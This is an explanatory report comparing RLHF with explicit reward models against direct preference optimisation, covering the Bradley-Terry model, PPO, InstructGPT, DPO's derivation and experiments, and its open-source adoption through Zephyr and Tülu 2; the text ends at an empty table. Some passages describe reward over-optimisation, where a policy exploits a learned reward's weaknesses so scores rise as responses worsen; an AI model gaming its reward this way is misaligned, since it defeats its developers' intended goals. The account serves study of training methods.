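# Direct preference optimisation and explicit reward models: why attention moved from one to the other, and what was lost

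## What is a reward model, and how is it used to train a language model?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but continuing a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Developers therefore train the model further, partly on preferences. People or other AI models compare responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to write more responses like the preferred ones.

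The older of the two main ways to make the adjustment has two stages. Developers first fit a second network, the reward model, whose score for a response should predict how well people would like it. Then they train the language model to write responses that score highly, using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. This is two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which combines the two stages by adjusting the language model directly on the compared responses. Open-source developers took up DPO quickly, while the larger laboratories by most accounts kept some form of learned scorer. DPO starts from the same mathematics as RLHF, so this report explains RLHF first.

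Both methods use the terms "policy" and "reference model". The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, used to measure how far the policy has moved.

### Why people compare responses

Most developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they pay people to write ideal answers and train the model to imitate them. This method has limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that good demonstrations are expensive, that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one.

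*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were equally useful for learning. A likely reason is that scores need a shared scale. Two people can agree on which answer is better, yet one might score it 5 out of 10 and the other 8.

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically just physics.

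### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair records only which response won, and reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams from match results, supplies the link. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward r, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the two rewards:

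P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the probability that one beats the other.

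A response with a reward of 102 has a 73% chance of being preferred to one with a reward of 101, the same as if the rewards were 2 and 1. Because only the difference matters, comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward, and a score of 2 is meaningful only relative to other scores. Developers choose the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged 0.

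The formula makes fairly strong assumptions about how people choose, and Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". In its plain form, it assumes that a single number captures the quality of a response and that all labellers share the same underlying preferences, which Liu and colleagues note is often false. It also implies that nobody ever picks the worse response when the gap in quality is large enough. Christiano and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

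### The network that produces the score

An explicit reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its final layer converts that list into a probability for each possible next token. In a reward model, the replacement layer is a scalar head, a linear layer that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so the head needs about 4,096 weights. The developer typically reads the score at the token that marks the end of the response, when the network has processed the prompt and the whole response.

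Training adjusts the head and the network beneath it together. For a prompt x with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The reward model is trained by ordinary binary classification, and the loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected response 1 point higher. Minimising the average loss over many thousands of pairs pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

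Reward models easily overfit by memorising their training pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfit in a single pass over the data because each response appeared in several pairs. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, and they still trained for only one pass.

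### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the policy. The objective is to maximise, on average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself writes,

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response and π_ref(y | x) the probability under the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, between the two models. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they part. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight.

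If the objective had no reward term, the best policy would be the unchanged reference model. The penalty is needed because the policy would otherwise move towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. The score could then keep rising while the responses got worse, a failure known as over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

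Suppose training has made each token of a 100-token response 10% more probable than it was under the reference model. The logarithm of the ratio between the response's two probabilities is then about 9.5. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so the penalty is 0.19. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a reward gap of 0.19 corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. A smaller improvement in reward would not offset the penalty.

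### One step of PPO

Most training works by computing how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This does not work directly here, because the model samples a response as a sequence of discrete tokens, and the objective cannot be differentiated through the sampling. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses and makes the higher-reward ones more probable. Early RLHF work on language models mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced for reinforcement learning in general.

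In InstructGPT, a training step starts with a batch of 512 prompts, and the current policy generates a response to each. The reward model scores each prompt and response together with a single number. At every token, the training program then subtracts a penalty equal to β times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

A single score for a whole response gives little information about which tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore uses another network, the value function, which estimates from a partly written response how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is roughly the difference between the reward that followed and the reward the value function predicted. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

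PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits how much the policy can change on one batch. It clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote the response, so that the policy gains nothing by moving further in the favoured direction. Ouyang and colleagues set the limit at 0.2, so if a token with a positive advantage began with a probability of 0.50, raising its probability above 0.60 brings no further gain. This clip applies within a single step and is measured from the policy that wrote the responses, unlike the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the reference model over the whole run.

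The program then discards the batch and starts again with new responses. The InstructGPT runs used 256,000 responses, or about 500 such steps. Throughout training, the developer has to run four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and value function) and keep generating text. Liu and colleagues count this computational load among PPO's main drawbacks.

### From Atari to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained software agents rather than language models, teaching them to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model fitted to these choices replaced the game's own score. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot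 a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. Contractors kept labelling during training, so the comparisons covered the agent's latest behaviour, and the researchers found that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, using a reward model built on the language model itself and a KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. The results on summarisation were mixed. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the models mostly copied sentences from the source. The labellers liked these summaries, but the researchers often disagreed with the labellers' judgements.

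Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into the labels, training their labellers, answering their questions in a chat room and measuring agreement throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these labels to the human-written summary 61% of the time. The output of a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries was preferred 43% of the time. Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained using the labels wrote longer summaries. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap.

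InstructGPT applied the same recipe to whatever customers asked of OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and training had three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward-model training on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts.
3. PPO against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

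Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all using a single 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute. The largest policy was therefore about 29 times the size of its reward model. Labellers still preferred its responses 85% of the time over those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's responses to GPT-3's.

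The reward model was a modest predictor of labellers' preferences. It picked the response that a labeller preferred 72.4% of the time for labellers whose comparisons it had trained on, and 69.6% of the time for labellers it had not. People disagreed among themselves nearly as much. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, hired to check the results, agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward model may still have had room to improve, but not a great deal. If two independent labellers agree 72.6% of the time, a scorer that always picked the majority's favourite would match a given labeller between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

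### Online, offline and on-policy

Three terms for where training responses come from are important when comparing PPO with DPO. Online training samples and scores new responses as it proceeds, while offline training uses a dataset fixed in advance. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained (the policy), rather than from other models or earlier versions of it. PPO is online and on-policy because each iteration collects data with the current policy before updating it (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024).

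Researchers use "offline" in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues call their work offline because they collected human labels in large batches between rounds of training, but their PPO stage still sampled new responses throughout. A reward model makes this combination possible because, once trained, it can score responses that no person has seen.

DPO in its original form is offline because it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. The set can start out on-policy if the developer sampled the responses from the model that training begins with. Strictly speaking, it becomes off-policy after the first update.

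## How does DPO train on preferences without a separate reward model?

DPO uses the same classification loss that developers use to fit a reward model, but it computes each response's score from the policy being trained. This score, called the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived this reward in four steps from the objective of two-stage RLHF.

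### Step 1: the best policy for a given reward

Suppose the reward of every response is already known. PPO searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty, but the problem also has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy starts from the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The products do not add up to 1, so the formula divides each of them by their sum over all possible responses:

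Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and β is 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. These add up to a Z of 2.79, and dividing by Z gives the best policy's probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%. If β is 10, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is stronger, so the best policy stays close to it, at 46%, 31% and 23%.

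The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Rearranging then leaves the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so the minimum occurs when the divergence is zero, at π = π*. Lambert works through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6*. A year before DPO, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presented the same formula as a Bayesian update with the reference model as the prior.

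The formula is hard to use directly for a real language model, because Z(x) sums over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need its own probability and reward.

### Step 2: the reward written in terms of the policy

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives:

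r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. Computing it takes one pass through each model, which gives the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, and these sum to the log-probability of the response. The other term contains Z(x) and is the same for every response to a given prompt, so leaving it out doesn't change the gaps between their rewards. In the example with three responses and β at 1, the implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and adding log Z, which is 1.03, gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

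### Step 3: the policy inside the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model needs only those gaps. When the expression from step 2 replaces each reward in σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), β · log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ( β · log( π*(y_1 | x) / π_ref(y_1 | x) ) − β · log( π*(y_2 | x) / π_ref(y_2 | x) ) )

The cancellation works because both responses answer the same prompt. It also works for full rankings of several responses, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the loss for them. Lambert says in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that developers use this version far less than the pairwise one.

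The term β · log Z(x) also matters in PPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that subtracting it from the reward would leave the best policy unchanged, but that without some such correction PPO's updates can be very noisy. Developers using PPO approximate the correction with a value function, which can itself be hard to train, or by subtracting the score of a human-written response, while DPO requires neither method.

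### Step 4: the loss

The best policy π* is unknown, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For a prompt x with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the scalar head's score. Both responses come from the dataset, so training involves no sampling, and the developer can differentiate the loss directly.

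Suppose β is 0.1. The chosen response has a log-ratio to the reference model of +2, so training has made it about 7.4 times as probable. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as probable as before. Multiplying by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, a gap of 0.5. The implied probability that people will prefer the chosen response is σ(0.5), or about 62%, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474.

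The table gives the same quantities for other gaps. The last column is the gradient weight, which equals 1 minus the modelled preference and sets how strongly a pair affects the next update.

| Gap in implicit reward (chosen minus rejected) | Modelled preference for the chosen response | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.049 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.974 | 0.62 |
| 0 (start of training) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
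| 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.05 |

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to fit the same preferences. To model a preference of 95%, the gap in implicit reward has to be about 3. The two log-ratios must then differ by 30 if β is 0.1, but only by 6 if β is 0.5. DPO never measures the KL divergence during training, and β affects the divergence only through this scaling.

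The gap can be positive even when the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, the implicit reward compares each response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. If the reference model made the rejected response 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one, the shift in the worked pair would still leave the rejected response about 7 times as probable.

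### What one update does

The gradient of the loss is:

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ stands for the change with respect to the network's weights. Training moves against the gradient. The part in square brackets therefore pushes up the probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the loss into two parts on these lines, one for each push, with the same weight on both. That weight applies to every token of both responses, so DPO has nothing like PPO's separate advantage for each token.

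The factor σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) is the gradient weight. In the worked pair it is σ(−0.5), or 0.38. If the log-ratios were the other way round, with −3 for the chosen response and +2 for the rejected one, the weight would be 0.62. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly have more influence because the loss is steeper there, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none. (In one appendix Rafailov and colleagues print the two terms inside σ in the opposite order, which would reverse this. Their main text has the correct version.)

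The weight also limits how far training pushes down a rejected response. Without it, training would keep lowering the response's log-probability, which has no lower limit, long after the policy had learned the pair. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without a weight that depends on the pair. On summarisation, it produced text that repeated the word "when" for line after line.

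DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses grows. For a given pair, this weight depends only on the gap, so both log-probabilities can fall during training, provided the rejected response's falls faster. This is called likelihood displacement, and it is one of the main problems of training on fixed pairs.

### A DPO run in practice

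In the original procedure, the developer samples two responses to each prompt from the reference model, has people pick the better one, and then minimises the loss on these pairs. Many developers would rather reuse a public dataset, whose responses came from another model. If that model is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as the reference model. Otherwise, they first fine-tune their own model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference model, so that it gives reasonable probabilities to text like that in the dataset.

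Training then needs four log-probabilities for each pair, one for each response under each of the two models. The reference model is frozen, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, and then remove it from memory. Lambert puts the saving at about half of peak memory. Rafailov and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of one millionth.

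### What Theorem 1 establishes

The derivation replaces a separate reward with one computed from a policy's probabilities. Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues shows that, in principle, this restriction excludes no rewards that matter.

They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, and they also have the same best policy, because adding a constant to every response's reward does not change which policy scores highest. Under two conditions, that β is above zero and that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, the theorem states:

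Every class of equivalent reward functions contains one of the form β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) for some model π.

The proof takes any reward and subtracts β · log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. The result has the required form, where π is the best policy for that reward. In the three-response example, this subtraction turns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class contains only one reward function of this form.

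This result describes which rewards the formula can express, but it does not guarantee that training will find the right one. In the result, "some model π" can assign any probabilities to responses, while a real network has a limited number of weights and can produce only some of those assignments. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the network cannot express the true reward, DPO settles on the closest fit the network can express. That fit depends on how often each pair occurs in the data, and can be poor even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

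The theorem also does not cover finite data. A single preference pair gives direct evidence about the difference in reward between two responses, but it does not determine the rewards of the other possible responses to that prompt. The policy's behaviour on those depends on how the network generalises from the pairs it was trained on.

Finally, the theorem covers only preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to rankings. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the model, each gap in reward is 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three figures, even though the preferences rank the responses consistently. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove this kind of error.

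An explicit reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss has the same limit. According to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, two-stage RLHF assumes that rewards for single responses can stand in for pairwise preferences, and that the reward model stays accurate on the policy's new responses. DPO makes only the first assumption. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies a further condition that must hold for the best RLHF policy to minimise the DPO loss, even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

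### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with other methods on three tasks. In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model with under a billion parameters, had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure success exactly. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and had the classifier label all six pairs in each set.

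They then made 22 training runs, using DPO, PPO, unlikelihood training and plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO runs trained on the classifier's own scores.

This last result is surprising because those PPO runs had a perfect reward and the two methods share an objective. Errors in the reward cannot have caused the gap, so the PPO runs must have optimised less well. Rafailov and colleagues tried both an off-the-shelf version of PPO and one they had tuned further, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether the fault lay in PPO itself or in these implementations.

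The summarisation task used Reddit posts and the human preference labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses words). DPO's win rate fell less at higher temperatures, where PPO's could drop to the level of the original GPT-J. DPO's best result also exceeded that of best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses from the starting model and keeps the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone brought no significant improvement.

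Rafailov and colleagues also asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare summaries. The volunteers preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if the judgements were independent, but it is somewhat larger because two people judged each pair of summaries.

In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% of the time when the question also asked for concision. The researchers used the second wording for their main results because it generally brought GPT-4's judgements closer to the human ones. That is a reasonable choice, but DPO's lead over PPO is small enough that the wording decides which method GPT-4 ranks first.

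The third task was dialogue, using an Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations with human preferences between two final responses. The researchers first fine-tuned the policy, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters called Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen responses. GPT-4 then judged whether its answers were more helpful than the chosen responses in the test data. Among the methods that needed little enough computation for normal use, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses. It performed about as well as best-of-N with 128 samples, or better.

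The dialogue task had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried one that other developers had released, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. They treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, so this experiment provides little evidence about how DPO compares with a good PPO run.

The labels and the judge were also imperfect. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered 9 and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The chosen response in the dataset was 11, and GPT-4, the judge, called 11 accurate and preferred it.

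### What the experiments left open

The largest policy in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest InstructGPT policy a year earlier. Rafailov and colleagues left testing DPO on much larger models to future work, along with two questions about how it behaves.

The DPO paper left open whether a DPO policy generalises to new kinds of input as well as a policy trained against an explicit reward model. PPO can train on extra prompts that have no human labels, which DPO in its original form cannot do. The paper's only evidence came from running the Reddit summarisers on news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. This favours DPO, but it compares only one pair of policies on one new kind of text. The paper suggests that a DPO policy might label responses to new prompts itself,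 but does not test the idea.

The other question was whether DPO over-optimises. In the dialogue task, the win rate dropped slightly late in training, but the researchers could not tell whether over-optimisation was the cause. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found that DPO does over-optimise, often before the end of a single pass through the data.

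## Why did open-source developers adopt DPO, and where do they use it now?

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but no open-source model trained with it was widely noticed until October. DPO needed less memory and far less code than PPO from the start, so those advantages alone cannot explain why it spread when it did. That autumn, developers also gained a large public set of preference pairs and found training settings that worked.

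### Open models before DPO

In March and April 2023, several groups released chat models built on openly available language models. In *Life after DPO*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Lambert (2024) lists Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Dolly among the first. Their developers trained all four with supervised fine-tuning. Alpaca's training data was 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and Vicuna's was ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

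A few developers did use reinforcement learning. StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model released in April 2023, was trained with PPO and was, by Lambert's account, the first open model to use RLHF. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 Chat in July but kept private the 1.4 million comparisons used in its RLHF stage, as *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports. The developers of Xwin-LM, a strong model released in September 2023, said they had used RLHF but published no paper or details.

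RLHF could work on open models, but other developers had few examples to follow. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce it when DPO came out, and that most open models described as "aligned" had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

### Memory and computing cost

A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 14 GB. PPO's four networks need 56 GB for their weights if all are this size. DPO's two need 28 GB, or 14 GB if the developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities in advance.

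Those figures leave out the gradients and the optimiser's state, which consists of running averages kept for each weight being trained. With Adam, the usual optimiser, these together typically add about 14 bytes per trained weight, or 98 GB for a 7-billion-parameter network. PPO trains two networks, the policy and the value function, while DPO trains only the policy.

| Method, with 7-billion-parameter networks | Weights only | With gradients and optimiser state |
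|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56 GB | 252 GB |
| DPO | 28 GB | 126 GB |
| DPO with cached reference scores | 14 GB | 112 GB |

By the fuller count, DPO needs half as much memory as PPO, and caching the reference scores saves a further 11%. The real gap varies, because both counts omit the intermediate results that a network stores during training. A developer can also reduce PPO's total by choosing a smaller reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

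The team behind Zephyr, the first DPO model to attract wide attention, probably had enough memory to use PPO instead. They trained the model at Hugging Face on 16 graphics processors with 80 GB each, or 1,280 GB in all (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). Memory mattered more to people with one or two processors, and to anyone training very large models. The Allen Institute for AI trained a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips in about a week. Lambert reports that a policy and a reward model of that size could "barely" fit on the same amount of hardware.

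PPO also spends much of its time generating text, which Lambert calls very slow without specialised software. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA estimated that their PPO run needed five times as much computation as their own method, SteerLM, and grouped DPO with the methods that needed about as much as SteerLM.

### Simpler code

The core of DPO is a few lines of code that subtract log-probabilities and apply the logistic function. The rest is ordinary supervised training, so developers could add DPO to the software they already used. PPO's training loop has several more parts, and developers can misconfigure each one.

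The best evidence that this influenced developers is the reasons they gave. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, the paper on the Allen Institute's Tülu 2 models, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) write that they chose DPO "due to the simplicity of its implementation". Tunstall and colleagues stress that DPO let them train in a few hours without sampling from the model.

Even so, the code was just as simple in June 2023 as in October. Lambert says people didn't work out the right data and settings until about the autumn.

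### A public set of AI-labelled pairs

The data came from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*. They thought open-source developers had made so little use of feedback mainly because preference data was scarce, and they set out to collect more of it without human labellers.

The UltraFeedback dataset contains 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4, answered each prompt. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. This produced about 256,000 scored responses, which yield 340,000 comparison pairs.

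To check the labels, the researchers had three students compare 400 pairs, drawn partly from UltraFeedback and partly from three test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among win, loss and tie. The students agreed with one another between 55% and 58% of the time. This fairly small test suggests that GPT-4 could stand in for a human labeller about as well as another human could.

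Developers who used another company's model as the labeller faced legal restrictions. OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, and Wang and colleagues cite this as a reason for paying about 200 human annotators instead.

Cui and colleagues, who did not collect UltraFeedback for DPO, used it as part of the training data for an explicit reward model, UltraRM. They then used UltraRM in two ways to improve UltraLM, an open 13-billion-parameter model. Best-of-16 sampling with UltraRM as the scorer raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark described below, from 77% to 92%. Running PPO against UltraRM raised its average win rate over three benchmarks from 53% to 70%. Because the data also worked well with a reward model, UltraFeedback explains why preference training took off that autumn better than it explains why DPO became the usual method. DPO's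 simplicity is a more likely reason for its adoption.

### The judge moved into the dataset

DPO's training loop uses no reward model, as people often point out, but with AI-labelled data another model has judged the responses before training begins. Tunstall and colleagues averaged GPT-4's scores for each response in UltraFeedback, took the highest-scoring of the four as the chosen response, and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one.

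One group paid for the judging, and everyone else could reuse the results without running a scorer. The drawback was that GPT-4 had scored only other models' responses, so Zephyr was trained without any scores for its own responses, which a PPO run would have included.

### Very low learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. For DPO, Tunstall and colleagues used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of their rate for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert calls such rates "weird" and says they have since become standard. Ivison and colleagues, who adopted Zephyr's settings, say the low rate is necessary for stable and effective training.

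It is hard to say how much this discovery contributed. Rafailov and colleagues had already used a learning rate of one millionth, only twice as high, so anyone who copied the original paper was close. Developers who started from rates typical of supervised fine-tuning would have set it far too high. The results for Zephyr and Tülu 2 compare training stages and model sizes, not learning rates, so they do not show how much a higher rate would have hurt performance.

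### Zephyr

Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a new open model from the French company Mistral, on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. They then ran three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback, with β set to 0.1. Each training run took two to four hours.

Zephyr's developers tested it on two benchmarks graded by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and for each one GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one from an older OpenAI model and picks the better one. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of the 6.86 scored by Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size trained with RLHF on human labels. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of its comparisons and Llama 2 Chat won 92.7%.

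Much of this success came from the base model. Mistral's own chat version, with no preference training, had already scored 6.84 on MT-Bench. Tunstall and colleagues also trained versions of Zephyr that isolate DPO's contribution:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on the best UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
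| Supervised fine-tuning, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Final Zephyr, with three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

One pass of DPO improved the MT-Bench score but left AlpacaEval almost unchanged, with a rise of 0.4 points that is well within the reported error of about 1.2. Three passes clearly improved both scores. Training on the difference between better and worse responses in UltraFeedback improved the model, whereas imitating the best responses (third row) made it worse.

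GPT-4 had labelled Zephyr's training pairs and also scored its answers on both benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output, and long answers even when they are wrong. They also left safety out of the project. When Ivison and colleagues gave Zephyr prompts designed to elicit hateful text, it produced toxic responses 64% of the time.

### Tülu 2

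Zephyr's developers did not know whether DPO would work on much larger models. A month later, Ivison and colleagues tested this on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They fine-tuned each model on about 326,000 examples, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback and Zephyr's settings. To their surprise, the settings worked without adjustment.

| Size | MT-Bench, before and after DPO | AlpacaEval | TydiQA (questions in several languages) | Average of seven tests |
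|---|---|---|---|---|
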